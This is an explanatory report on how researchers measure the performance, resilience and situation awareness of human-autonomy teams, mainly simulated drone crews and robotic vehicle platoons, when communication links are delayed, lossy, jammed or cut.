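# Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams When Communications Are Degraded or Denied: Metrics, Monitoring and Recovery

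## What is a human-autonomy team, and what does a bad link do to it?

A human-autonomy team has at least one person and at least one autonomous agent, with distinct roles, who depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Drone crews are a common example, and other teams pair soldiers with robotic vehicles or rescuers with machines that search collapsed buildings. The members often work far apart, so they can act as a team only while they can exchange messages. When communications are degraded, the link still works but delivers messages late, incompletely, at a low rate or with errors. When communications are denied, the team has no usable link for some period. Assessing a team in those conditions means finding out how much of its work it still completes, how soon anyone notices the problem, and what helps it recover.

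Researchers define human-autonomy teams slightly differently. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, require only that people and intelligent agents act interdependently toward team-level goals. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, also requires the agent to fill a unique role and have a significant degree of agency, and counts 76 empirical studies that meet these criteria. The newer term "human-AI teaming" also covers software with no physical body. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teaming and concluded that coordination, communication and safety are more immediate problems with physical robots.

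Agency separates autonomy from automation. Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019), in *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, adopt definitions in which automation replaces all or part of a human task with a mechanical or computerized process that still needs human supervision, while autonomy is an agent's ability to govern its own actions, goals and states. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot who sets an autopilot's heading much as one picks a floor in an elevator, but who would balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. They concede that both machines run on algorithms, so the distinction depends partly on the observer. It still matters when the link fails, because an autopilot holds its last heading and others can work out roughly where it went, whereas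 an autonomous wingman may pick a new course that nobody else knows.

The rest of this report uses the example of a three-seat drone crew, which researchers have studied in a long series of simulator experiments. Bibyk, Blaha and Myers (2021) describe the task in *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*. A navigator holds the route and its restrictions, a pilot flies, and a photographer runs the camera. In 40-minute missions, they try to photograph as many ground targets as they can. In some experiments, a computer model flies the aircraft. In others, such as *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, a trained experimenter in another room plays the pilot with a restricted vocabulary while the other two believe they are working with software (the Wizard of Oz method). The laboratory crew all sit on the ground, but this report's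 example places the software pilot aboard the aircraft, so every message to or from it crosses a radio link.

### What travels over the link

A good photograph requires the right airspeed and altitude and a position within a set radius of the target. If speed or altitude is still changing, the photograph fails, so the pilot needs the required values well before arrival. The navigator can send them in a line as short as "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5", which means 200 to 500 knots, 1,000 to 2,000 feet and within five nautical miles. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* describes how the pilot and photographer then negotiate altitude and airspeed, and how the photographer tells the others how the picture turned out.

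| Message | Direction | What happens if it does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and restrictions | Navigator to pilot | The drone flies the old plan, or reaches the target at the wrong height or speed |
| Position and status reports | Pilot to both people | The map shows where the drone used to be, and the photographer cannot tell whether its altitude has settled |
| Video and photographs | Camera to photographer | Nobody can judge the picture, so the drone leaves too early or circles for nothing |
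| Requests | Photographer to pilot | The drone keeps an altitude that spoils the picture |
| Acknowledgements | Receiver to sender | The sender cannot tell a lost command from a lost reply |

When an acknowledgement doesn't arrive, the navigator's natural response is to send the command again. Repeating "descend to 1,500 feet" does no harm, but repeating "descend 500 feet" takes the drone down 1,000 feet in total if the pilot also received the first command.

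How a crew divides information among its messages also changes the effect of losing one. The computer pilot that Bibyk and colleagues studied could not resolve references across several texts, so the experimenters told the crews to put all the data for a waypoint into one message. Current language models don't have this difficulty, but the choice still matters when messages can be lost. If the single message is lost, the pilot has no data for the waypoint, and the gap is obvious. Crews without that instruction more often spread the restrictions over several messages and left out any that did not apply, so not mentioning altitude could mean "no altitude restriction". If an altitude message is lost, the pilot may fly on with a plan that looks complete but is wrong.

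### How links fail

Latency is the time between sending a message and its arrival. *A One-Way Delay Metric for IP Performance Metrics (IPPM)* (Almes, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2016), the internet standard on the subject, defines it as the time from when the first bit leaves to when the last bit arrives. Measuring one-way latency requires closely synchronized clocks at both ends. Round-trip latency can be measured with one clock, but it combines the delays of two paths that may behave very differently.

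Jitter is variation in latency. Demichelis and Chimento's *IP Packet Delay Variation Metric for IP Performance Metrics (IPPM)* avoids the word because engineers use it in more than one sense, and defines delay variation as the difference in one-way delay between two chosen packets. A crew can get used to a steady delay more easily than a varying one. Jitter can also reverse the order of messages. For example, a navigator might send a mistaken command and correct it two seconds later. If the command takes six seconds to arrive and the correction takes one, the pilot receives the correction three seconds before the mistaken command.

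Packet loss is the share of packets that never arrive or arrive too late. Almes and colleagues treat a packet as lost once it exceeds a waiting limit chosen by whoever is measuring. A restriction that reaches the pilot after the drone has passed the target is lost to the crew, even if the network log records a delivery.

Throughput is the amount of data the link delivers per second. At 100 kilobits per second, the navigator's line of restrictions takes a few milliseconds to send, but a two-megabyte photograph takes 160 seconds. A drop in throughput can therefore cut off the photographer while the navigator notices no change.

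In a one-way failure, messages still pass in one direction. The pilot may receive every command while its position reports are lost, or its reports may get through while the commands are lost. From the ground, both cases can look like an agent that has stopped answering. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, has a round-trip loss measure that counts a failure in either direction, so it cannot show which direction failed.

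Jamming is deliberate interference with a signal. The definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes radiating electromagnetic energy to prevent or reduce the use of a signal. *Improving the Operation and Development of Global Positioning System (GPS) Equipment* (2023), a US government paper, distinguishes jamming from accidental interference only by intent, since both overwhelm the receiver with noise. Strong enough noise causes full denial, but distance, terrain or a broken radio can also cause it.

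Spoofing leaves the link working but puts false content on it. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, describes packets whose source address has been altered so that they seem to come from a trusted sender. A forged command to the pilot would be an example. An attacker can also fake the satellite signals that the drone uses to work out its position. FAA's *GPS Interference*, a briefing from the US aviation regulator, explains that this is easy because the signals are very weak and carry no authentication or encryption, and most devices accept whatever they receive. An honest pilot then sends prompt, intact reports that give the wrong position for the drone. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, which reproduces the regulator's advice to aircrews, lists mistrust of cockpit systems, late responses to alerts and poorer crew coordination among the possible effects.

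The effect also depends on which link fails. The robotic combat vehicle platoon that Huang and colleagues analyzed has two sections, each with one crewed vehicle and two uncrewed ones. Two people operate each vehicle, and all the operators in a section ride together in the crewed one. If jamming cut the operator-to-agent link to both uncrewed vehicles in a section, the operators could still agree on a plan over the intercom but could not send it to those vehicles. If only the link between the two uncrewed vehicles fails, each may still follow its own operators' commands but cross the other's path, unless the operators relay the missing information. If the link between the two crewed vehicles fails, each section can still work together, but the two sections cannot coordinate with each other.

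Communication between people also fails when the equipment works. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate from 2000 that communication errors lay behind 70% to 80% of aviation accidents over the previous two decades. The figure is old and concerns human crews, but many of those errors would not have shown up in a network log.

### Age of information

Delay, loss and reporting rate all affect how out of date the navigator's map is. Age of information combines their effects in one measure, the time since the sender generated the newest report that the receiver holds. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser introduced it in 2012, according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026). Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, write it as t − u(t), where t is the present time and u(t) is the timestamp on the newest report received. Latency is only the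 time a message takes to arrive, so it doesn't measure how old the receiver's information has become. If the last position report took two seconds to arrive and nothing has come in the minute since, its latency was two seconds but the map is 62 seconds old.

Plotted over time, age makes a sawtooth. It climbs by one second every second, and at each arrival it drops to the delay of the report that has just come in. To find its average height, let the delay be a constant d and let Y be the gap between the sending times of successive reports that get through. The general result in Yates and colleagues then reduces to

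mean age = d + E[Y²] / (2E[Y]),

where E means the average. The square is there because a long gap does double damage: the age climbs higher, and it stays high for longer.

Now suppose the drone reports every T seconds and the link loses each report independently with probability p. The number of attempts per delivery follows a geometric distribution, which gives E[Y] = T/(1 − p) and E[Y²] = T²(1 + p)/(1 − p)². Substituting these,

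mean age = d + T(1 + p) / (2(1 − p)).

With a report every 10 seconds and a delay of 2 seconds, the map is on average 7 seconds old if no reports are lost. The mean age rises to 9.5 seconds at 20% loss, 17 at 50% and 97 at 90%. Reporting every 5 seconds instead brings the mean age at 50% loss back down to 9.5 seconds. But Yates and colleagues warn that a sender transmitting as fast as it can may fill the queue, so that every report is stale on arrival. Sending reports less often can therefore keep the map more current when the link is congested.

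The formula treats losses as independent, but jamming, hills and buildings produce bursts, in which one loss makes the next more likely. Suppose a jammer blocks the link for five minutes, leaves it clear for five, and repeats. Half the reports still go missing, but the gaps between those that arrive are now mostly 10 seconds, with an occasional gap of 310, and the mean age is 84.5 seconds instead of 17. Just before contact returns, the map is more than five minutes old. At 200 knots, the drone covers a little under one nautical mile in 17 seconds and about 17 nautical miles in five minutes.

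Engineers often represent such a channel with the Gilbert-Elliott model, which switches at random between good and bad states. *A Min-plus Model of Age-of-Information with Worst-case and Statistical Bounds* (2021) uses an on-off version to calculate ages of information that the system will rarely exceed. Such a bound is more useful than an average for a crew under jamming, and a loss percentage is nearly useless without the lengths of the outages.

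### Why network figures do not give the team's performance

Even a complete record of delays and losses would not show how many targets the crew photographed, partly because the effect of a delay depends on how much time the crew has to spare. Say the drone is 20 nautical miles from the edge of the target circle, flying at 200 knots, and needs two minutes to change altitude and settle. It will reach the circle in six minutes, so the navigator's message can arrive up to four minutes late and the drone will still be ready. From three nautical miles out, the drone has 54 seconds, which is too little time even over a perfect link. Lyons and colleagues observe that effective teams send information to teammates before they need it. A crew that does this can tolerate delays that would make another crew miss its targets.

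The other part is how fast old information becomes inaccurate. Yates and colleagues contrast stable systems, where the error in an estimate levels off as the information ages, with unstable ones, where it grows exponentially. A drone circling a known point under its own control is close to the stable case, while an aircraft that tips over without constant correction from the ground is unstable.

*Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (2026) models a controller that receives a system's state at each step with a fixed probability. In a simple version of that model, identical network statistics can produce either a bounded or an unbounded average error, depending on how fast the error grows between updates. If p is the probability of loss and the error is multiplied by a at every step without an update, a run of i losses has probability (1 − p)pⁱ, while the squared error grows roughly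 as a²ⁱ. The average squared error therefore stays finite only if pa² is below 1. At 50% loss, the average settles if the error grows by 30% a step (pa² = 0.845), but has no upper limit if the error grows by 50% a step (pa² = 1.125).

A team can also be in trouble when its network appears healthy. In *FlyBlind*, Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) recorded position reports about 12 seconds old and map errors of tens of metres on a drone testbed while the usual delay and availability figures looked normal. Some faults do not involve the network. In the drone-crew experiments, an automation failure is a fault in a display or control, such as a screen that stops showing altitude, and an autonomy failure is a fault in the agent's own behavior, such as leaving a target early. Either can make the crew miss a photograph even when every packet arrives on time, so experimenters score the crew's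 targets and alarms directly.

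## How is the team's performance scored when messages fail?

The three-seat drone crew comes from a simulator at Arizona State University, where researchers have developed several ways to score a crew while something is going wrong. *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes the simulator and two of the experiments run on it. The simulator has seven consoles, three for the crew and four for experimenters. Each crew member has three screens, for their own job, the drone's status and text chat. In a 40-minute mission the crew flies to between 11 and 20 targets. In both experiments a person posed as the "agent" (the Wizard of Oz method), so that it failed in a controlled way for every crew.

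In the first experiment, 22 crews flew ten missions each. Every mission after the first included one automation failure and one autonomy failure, each lasting five to seven minutes. In the second, 30 crews flew five missions each and faced some harder failures. One was a communication cut, which each crew faced once. The photographer's messages stopped reaching the pilot, but the pilot's still reached the photographer. The pilot had no sign that anything was wrong, and the crew could get around the cut only by passing the photographer's requests through the navigator. Most of the other failures left the chat working but made the crew depend on it more, for example by blanking the pilot's altitude and airspeed so that teammates had to supply them. The scores therefore suit a crew that is losing messages, but the experiments provide little direct evidence about message loss.

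### Mission score, efficiency and failures overcome

The mission score covers the whole flight. A crew starts with 1,000 points and loses some for missed targets, time spent in warning or alarm states, and fuel and battery use. The score summarizes the mission reasonably well but doesn't clearly show how the crew handled a failure. Two seven-minute failures take up 14 of the 40 minutes, so a crew that handles both badly can still finish with a respectable total if it flies well the rest of the time.

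The overcome score is 1 if the crew gets a good photograph of the target affected by the failure, and 0 if it doesn't. It is easy to interpret, but a crew that solves the problem in 30 seconds gets the same score as one that solves it just before time runs out.

Target processing efficiency is scored from 0 to 1,000 for each target, and falls the longer the drone spends inside the target's radius before the crew gets its photograph. Grimm and colleagues don't define a good score, so a 900 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Timing starts when the drone enters the radius. If the navigator's restrictions arrive late and the drone waits outside for them, the delay doesn't lower the score for that target, though the crew may run out of time for later ones.

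### The ground truth resilience score

To see how well a crew bounces back, Grimm and colleagues compare its efficiency on two consecutive targets:

ground truth resilience score = efficiency on the next target − efficiency on the failure target.

The researchers call this score "ground truth" because they use it to check their measures of how a crew reorganizes after a failure. They illustrate it with one stronger and one weaker performance for each of three failures. One was a hybrid failure, which combined a display fault with a pilot that left the target early. Another was a cyberattack, in which a hijacked pilot gave the crew false information.

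| Failure | Efficiency on failure target | Efficiency on next target | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, stronger performance | 938.49 | 974.24 | 35.75 |
| Autonomy, weaker performance | 622.4 | 935.21 | 312.81 |
| Hybrid, stronger performance | 948 | 927.65 | −20.35 |
| Hybrid, weaker performance | 725.15 | 880.08 | 154.93 |
| Cyberattack, stronger performance | 974.15 | 979.79 | 5.64 |
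| Cyberattack, weaker performance | 458.08 | 852.96 | 394.88 |

In every pair, the performance with the higher resilience score was worse on both targets. The crew that scored 312.81 lost far more efficiency during the autonomy failure than the crew that scored 35.75, and it was still slightly behind on the next target. It scored higher only because it had more lost efficiency to recover. Ranking crews by resilience score would therefore put those hurt most by failures at the top.

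The score is hard to interpret partly because resilience can mean either robustness (keeping performance up during a disturbance) or recovery (returning to good performance after a fall). A large positive score indicates recovery, but a score near zero can come from a robust crew that did well on both targets or from a crew that did badly on both. When Grimm and colleagues sorted crews by their most frequent pattern, 29 did well on both targets, 19 did badly on both, nine did badly and then well, and none did well and then badly. (These add up to 57 although only 52 crews took part, possibly because some crews tied between two patterns.) So 48 of the 57 fall into patterns that tend to produce a small score, and they include both the best crews and the worst.

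Grimm and colleagues argue that the score mostly reflects robustness and recovery, because it correlates strongly and negatively with efficiency on the failure target. The correlations are −0.63 for autonomy failures in the first experiment, and −0.67 for the hybrid failure and −0.76 for the cyberattack in the second. But subtraction alone can produce similar correlations. If efficiency on the failure target (X) and efficiency on the next target (Y) are unrelated and have the same standard deviation σ, the covariance of X with the score, Y − X, is −σ², and the standard deviation of the score is √2σ. The correlation between X and the score is then −1/√2, or about −0.71. The published values are close to this, so they are weak evidence about how crews recover.

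The remedy is to publish both efficiencies instead of only the difference, as Grimm and colleagues recommend. It would also help to publish the crew's efficiency on a similar target before the failure. Without that earlier figure, readers can't tell whether a crew at 622.4 has just lost a third of its efficiency or always works at that level.

### Depth, duration and the starting level

With a starting level, one can measure the whole dip. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, sets out the formulas for individuals who receive AI advice, and suggests applying the same logic to a team's output. Divide performance at each moment by performance before the failure to get p(t), which is 1 when the team works at its normal level. The shortfall is 1 − p(t), or zero if the team is doing better than normal. Adding up the shortfall over time gives the area lost under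 the performance curve:

area lost = ∫ max(0, 1 − p(t)) dt.

If a crew's performance falls by 40% for two minutes, the area is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the crew loses the equivalent of 0.8 minutes of normal work. If performance falls by 20% for five minutes, the crew loses 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 minutes. The shallower fall therefore loses more work, although a ranking by deepest drop would rate the 40% fall as worse.

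Whether area is the right measure depends on the task. It suits a crew that photographs a steady stream of targets, because lost output is roughly what matters there. But an 80% drop in performance for one minute and an 8% drop for ten minutes both have an area of 0.8. If the drone is flying low near a hillside, the crew can probably tolerate the long, slight drop but may crash during the short, deep one. Liu therefore also reports the deepest drop.

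Liu also divides the area by the length of the observation period, so the result depends on that length. Over ten minutes, the two falls above become average losses of 8% and 10%. Over a full 40-minute mission they become 2% and 2.5%, and both look trivial. The curve is also hard to draw for a drone crew. With 11 to 20 targets in 40 minutes, the crew reaches one every two to four minutes, so a two-minute fall could start and end between photographs. An experimenter would have to average over several targets or crews, or track something that changes continuously, such as the drone's distance from its planned altitude.

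Liu's reanalysis of a chess experiment applies the calculation to real data. Players received advice from an AI whose quality dropped sharply after the twentieth of 30 trials. They chose an advantageous move 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the drop, 20.8% in the five trials after it and 32.8% in the last five. The two later rates are 0.30 and 0.47 of the baseline, so the losses are 0.70 and 0.53, which average about 0.62. Players therefore preserved 0.385 of their normal performance. When Liu used all 20 earlier trials as the baseline instead of the last ten, the same data gave a score of 0.443, so a report of such a score has to include the baseline.

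A retention ratio is simpler. It divides performance during the failure by performance before it. Suppose one team falls from 90 points to 63 and another from 60 to 54. The first team retains 70% of its performance and the second retains 90%, but the first still scores higher during the failure. A commander choosing a team for a mission under jamming would want the first team, while an engineer looking for a weakness to fix should investigate why that team lost 27 points. Ratios also become erratic when the baseline is small. If a crew normally photographs two targets in some period, one lucky photograph changes its retention by 50 percentage points. Liu excluded players from the individual summaries if their baseline was below 30%.

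Looking only at performance during the failure is no better. In a trip-planning experiment that Liu also reanalyzed, accuracy after misleading advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, but people had done about as badly on the harder versions before they saw the advice. On average, the advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, from 47.3% to 45.7%. Drone crews could likewise seem more vulnerable to failures than they are if the failures occurred on the harder targets.

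Researchers also score the time a team takes to respond. Huang and colleagues give a formula from Hoffman and Hancock, two researchers who study resilience in work systems:

R = 100 × (i − r) / t,

where r is when the team recognizes that it must change something, i is when it has put the change in place, and t is the length of the event. Smaller values are better. Take a seven-minute communication cut. If the photographer realizes after 60 seconds that the pilot isn't receiving anything, and the crew has a relay through the navigator working at 186 seconds, R is 30. If another photographer takes 300 seconds to realize it and the relay is working at 342 seconds, R is 10. The second crew gets the better score after losing nearly twice as much time, because the formula leaves out the time before anyone noticed. With silent failures that is often the most expensive part, so a tester should report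 r separately.

In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues used the same idea to score the 22 drone crews, based on when members sent messages. One score was the share of the 2,400-second mission a crew took to design a new way of working, and the other was the share it took to carry it out. Crews were more resilient, and made better progress toward targets, during automation failures than during autonomy failures. One explanation they offer is that people take longer to recognize odd behavior by the agent than a blank screen.

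### Who knew, and who needed to know

Whether a crew gets its photograph depends partly on luck, so experimenters also measure situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defines as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For a team, they measure how well the team as a whole notices what matters and gets that information to the members who need it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) argues that testers should first agree on a standard way to measure individual awareness, because teams that include AI will need more complex models.

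Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks each person questions with known answers, such as where the drone is, whether its altitude has settled and what a teammate is doing. The team's score is usually the sum or average of its members' scores.

Gorman, Cooke and Winner (2006), in *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, question whether every member needs to be aware of the situation independently, and whether that would be enough. They propose Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), which looks at what members do when they meet a "roadblock", an unexpected event that calls for a joint response. An observer ticks boxes on a sheet to record who noticed the roadblock first, who discussed it, who took part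 in the solution and whether the team overcame it. The observer then compares this sheet with an ideal one, which shows only the communication that the solution requires. The hit rate is the share of necessary boxes that the observer ticked, and the false alarm rate is the share of unnecessary boxes ticked. If the ideal sheet has five ticks and four blanks, and the observer ticks four of the five necessary boxes and one of the four unnecessary ones, the team's hit rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 25%.

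*Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Kim, 2021) used both methods on 22 teams. Each team had a coordinator, who could see a map but not the battlefield, and two operators with simulated robotic vehicles. Kim paused each of the two missions once for SAGAT. She scored CAST from recordings of nine routine artillery calls and four surprises, such as a robotic vehicle losing its vision and needing another to lead it out.

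SAGAT and CAST scores were not significantly correlated across the 22 teams (r = −0.22). Teams with higher SAGAT scores tended to overcome more roadblocks (r = 0.56), but the CAST hit rate was almost unrelated to the number overcome (r = −0.07). Kim had given half the teams a detailed task list for each role and the other half a rough outline to work out among themselves. On artillery calls, the teams with detailed lists had a higher CAST hit rate (0.93 against 0.89), but SAGAT scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

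Kim still considers CAST closer to team efficiency because it captures interaction instead of adding up what individuals know. In these data, however, SAGAT was the better guide to whether teams solved their problems. CAST may have done less well because average hit rates ran from 0.85 to 0.94 across conditions, which made good teams hard to distinguish. A team can also tell the right person and still fail because the instruction was wrong. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.22 for the correlation between the two methods, and from about 0.18 to 0.79 for the correlation between SAGAT and roadblocks. The study supports using both methods, but 22 teams are too few to settle which is better.

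Kim did not cut or delay the link on purpose, but everyone shared one voice line, and people talking over each other caused late reports and misunderstandings. When SAGAT is used with a bad link, a navigator whose map is a minute old will give the wrong position for the drone however closely they are watching, so the experimenter should record what each person could have known as well as what was true. Freezing the mission during an outage also gives people time to realize that the map has stopped moving. In an alternative called SPAM, people answer the questions while the task continues, but this takes some of their attention away from the task.

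In CAST, the ideal sheet depends on the state of the link. When the link is working, the photographer's request doesn't need to go through the navigator, and sending it that way would count as a false alarm. During the communication cut, that route is the only solution, so an observer still using the normal sheet would wrongly mark the crew down for taking it.

Counting messages is a poor substitute for either method. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, Josten (2026) accepts communication as evidence of team thinking only if it carries task-relevant information, another member takes it up, and it changes the team's shared understanding, plan or coordination. If a navigator sends the same command six times because no acknowledgement comes back, the message count rises by six even though the pilot may have received none of them.

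### Workload, trust and cognitive efficiency

Two crews can take the same photographs with very different amounts of effort, and a crew that is close to its limit may not cope with another failure. The usual measure of effort is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task and their own performance, effort and frustration. The Arizona State researchers gave it to their crews, and asked about trust in the agent at the end of each session in the first experiment and at the final debriefing in the second. By then a crew had seen several kinds of failure, so a low rating could reflect a misunderstood message, a broken display or tiredness after hours in the simulator.

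Huang and colleagues regard self-ratings as often biased but still useful, because people act on their impressions even when those impressions are wrong. A navigator who distrusts the pilot may check every command, even if the pilot is reliable. Researchers can also infer trust from behavior, as Army vehicle trials have done, but a bad link makes that evidence less reliable too. An operator may take manual control because they distrust the software, or because its status reports have stopped.

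Better self-assessment doesn't guarantee better results either. In a logical-reasoning experiment that Liu reanalyzed, a tutorial reduced the average self-assessment error of people who had misjudged their own performance from 1.67 to 1.14. But people who took it were no better at resisting wrong advice from the AI.

Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, combined effort and results in one number. They studied 28 US soldiers in two teams of 14, each of which fought ten simulated missions over five days with crewed and robotic vehicles. In half of the missions, software suggested when members should switch tasks and let them reassign work. Cognitive efficiency is standardized performance minus standardized workload:

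efficiency = z(performance) − z(workload),

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Performance was the time taken to finish the mission, with shorter times counting as better, and workload came from the soldiers' NASA-TLX ratings without the question about their own performance.

Efficiency was about half a standard deviation higher with the software, rising by 0.70 in the team whose members knew each other less well and by 0.20 in the other. Mullins and Fiore suggest that the software helps more when teammates are unfamiliar with each other, but with only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the gap. They also found that drivers and gunners benefited more than commanders. Everyone in a team shared the same mission time, so differences between roles in the same mission can only come from the workload ratings. The commanders' smaller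 gain therefore means the software did less to lighten their work, but it doesn't show whether they did their jobs any better.

Very different teams can also have the same difference between performance and workload. A team that is one standard deviation faster than average with average workload scores +1, and so does a team that is one standard deviation slower than average with workload two standard deviations below average. Mullins and Fiore imposed no communication failures, but these could easily produce the second kind of team, because operators may have nothing to do but wait while the link is down, and they will rate that as easy work. A test with a degraded link should report performance and workload separately as well as the difference.

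### Which scores are available during a mission?

| Score | Earliest time it is available | What delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission score | Running total during the mission, final score at the end | The crew can still lose points |
| Target processing efficiency | As the crew finishes each target | The software needs the time in the radius and the result of the photograph |
| Failure overcome | When the crew gets a good photograph or loses its chance | Someone has to judge the photograph |
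| Ground truth resilience score | After the next target | It needs two efficiencies |
| Retention ratio | During the failure | It needs a baseline from before the failure |
| Area lost | Running total during the failure, final value after recovery | The dip has to end |
| Time to recognize and respond | Usually after the mission | Someone has to find the moment of recognition in the messages |
| SAGAT | During the mission, at a pause | The team has to stop work |
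| CAST | After the mission in Kim's study | An observer has to code the recordings |
| NASA-TLX and trust ratings | Usually after a mission or session | People have to stop and answer |
| Cognitive efficiency | After all the missions in the comparison | Standardizing needs the averages for the whole set |

The simulator's software automatically calculates the mission score, target processing efficiency and the resilience score. Grimm and colleagues think the software could also classify crews as robust, recovering or struggling while they fly. But the resilience score comes one target too late to help a crew with the failure it measures.

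In 2020, Huang and colleagues listed automatic, unobtrusive and real-time scoring as future goals. Some of this has since become easier. Mullins and Fiore used software to transcribe their soldiers' speech and identify the speakers, and a language model could now fill in most of a CAST sheet from a live transcript. Someone would still have to supply the ideal sheet. Experimenters can prepare it in advance because they choose the failures, but on a real mission nobody knows beforehand which message will go missing.

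Live scoring also depends on the link it is meant to assess. The simulator's software receives every photograph and alarm immediately, but a real ground station receives only what gets through. If the drone takes a perfect picture during a ten-minute outage, the ground station cannot score that target until contact returns. Only a computer aboard the drone could keep score during the outage, and it would have no record of what the people on the ground knew or were trying to send.

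## How much do delay and message loss reduce performance?

Delay slows operators down because they have to wait to see what each action did. Suppose someone moves a robot arm in ten steps of three seconds each, which takes 30 seconds on a perfect link. With a two-second round trip, they move for three seconds, wait two seconds for the picture to catch up, and move again, so the same job takes 50 seconds. Researchers call this strategy move-and-wait. For n moves of m seconds each and a round trip of d seconds,

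total time = n(m + d).

The added time depends on the number of moves, not their length. Five moves of six seconds each would take 40 seconds, and a single instruction that the arm could carry out by itself would take 32. But mistakes have more time to build up during a long move, and correcting them takes extra moves.

An aircraft can't stop between moves, so a person flying it by hand has to keep steering from an old picture. Say the aircraft has drifted to the right. The operator steers left, sees no change and steers further left. By the time the first correction shows on the screen, the second is already on its way, and the aircraft swings past its course. A simple model of this is

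dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ),

where x is the distance off course, τ is the round-trip delay and k is how strongly the operator corrects. Without delay, the error shrinks for any positive k. With delay, the swings die out only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. An operator with a k of 4 per second is stable with a delay of a quarter of a second (kτ = 1), but with half a second (kτ = 2) each swing is larger than the last. They can regain control by correcting more gently, with k below about 3.1, but then the aircraft takes longer to return to its course and can't follow one that changes quickly.

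An operator on a slow link gives up speed, accuracy or both. The loss depends on how fast the task changes, how messages reach the machines, and what the machines can do between messages.

### Fast and slow tasks

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people steered a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, with their commands delayed by 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. For both speed and accuracy, the first 100-millisecond increase to make a significant difference was from 200 to 300 milliseconds.

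Speed did not fall significantly when delay rose from 400 to 500 milliseconds, and Chen and colleagues conclude that people had stopped slowing down. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence for that conclusion. The midpoints of the confidence intervals suggest that speed still fell about 60% as much over that step as it did between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

The participants also wore caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Three signals that earlier research had linked to mental workload first changed significantly between 100 and 200 milliseconds, while driving first changed significantly between 200 and 300. At 200 milliseconds, people were probably working harder to drive about as well as before, so driving performance alone would understate the effect of a short delay. The signals didn't change significantly between 400 and 500 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues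 think people had reached the limit of the effort they could give, but the participants may also have slowed down enough to stop the task getting harder. The researchers suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, although driving was already worse at 300.

Chen and colleagues present their recordings of brain activity as the first from people operating mobile robots. Ye, Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *Brain Functional Connectivity under Teleoperation Latency*, had already recorded the brain activity of 41 people doing a simulated manipulation task with a remote robot. Delay increased connectivity within and between brain areas involved in planning and movement, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher mental load.

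Software that can't adapt to a delay may fail more abruptly than a person. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a program with no human operator steered a simulated vehicle in 180 runs. It stayed in its lane reliably when the video arrived up to 150 milliseconds late, but its completion rate collapsed between 150 and 225 milliseconds. Delaying the commands as well made it fail sooner. The kτ model predicts roughly this pattern for a controller that always corrects with the same strength. Chen and colleagues' drivers got worse more gradually, probably because they slowed down.

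Air combat is a much harder test. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) put 29 fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator and delayed the response to their controls by up to 1.25 seconds. Each pilot flew 12 one-on-one fights, half starting head-on at 450 knots and half side by side at 250 knots. The score depended only on the two aircraft's positions near the end of the fight, and ranged from 1 for a pilot directly behind the enemy and pointing at it to −1 for a pilot directly in front.

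A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and pilots often didn't notice it. At one second, the average score was 0.197 lower in the fast fights and 0.351 lower in the slow ones. At 1.25 seconds, the gap was smaller, with scores 0.406 lower in the fast fights and 0.470 lower in the slow ones. Thirtyacre attributes the difference to how pilots fly in each kind of fight. In a fast fight, a pilot can hold one long turn and notices the delay only when tightening or easing it. In a slow fight, the pilot has to keep rolling the aircraft in new directions, and the delay often makes the roll overshoot. So the speed of the vehicle may matter less than how often the operator has to do something new.

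The pilots couldn't stop and wait, but Thirtyacre saw what might be a "dynamic move-and-wait", in which they spent most of their time trying to fly the current maneuver as intended and only occasionally looked at what the enemy was doing. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

Even with a delay of 1.25 seconds, pilots could hold an attacking position, but they had the better aircraft. They pulled up to 11 g in turns, while the enemy never exceeded 7.3 g. Thirtyacre expects that pilots with the same drop in score would probably lose a fight between equal aircraft, though the experiment didn't include such a fight.

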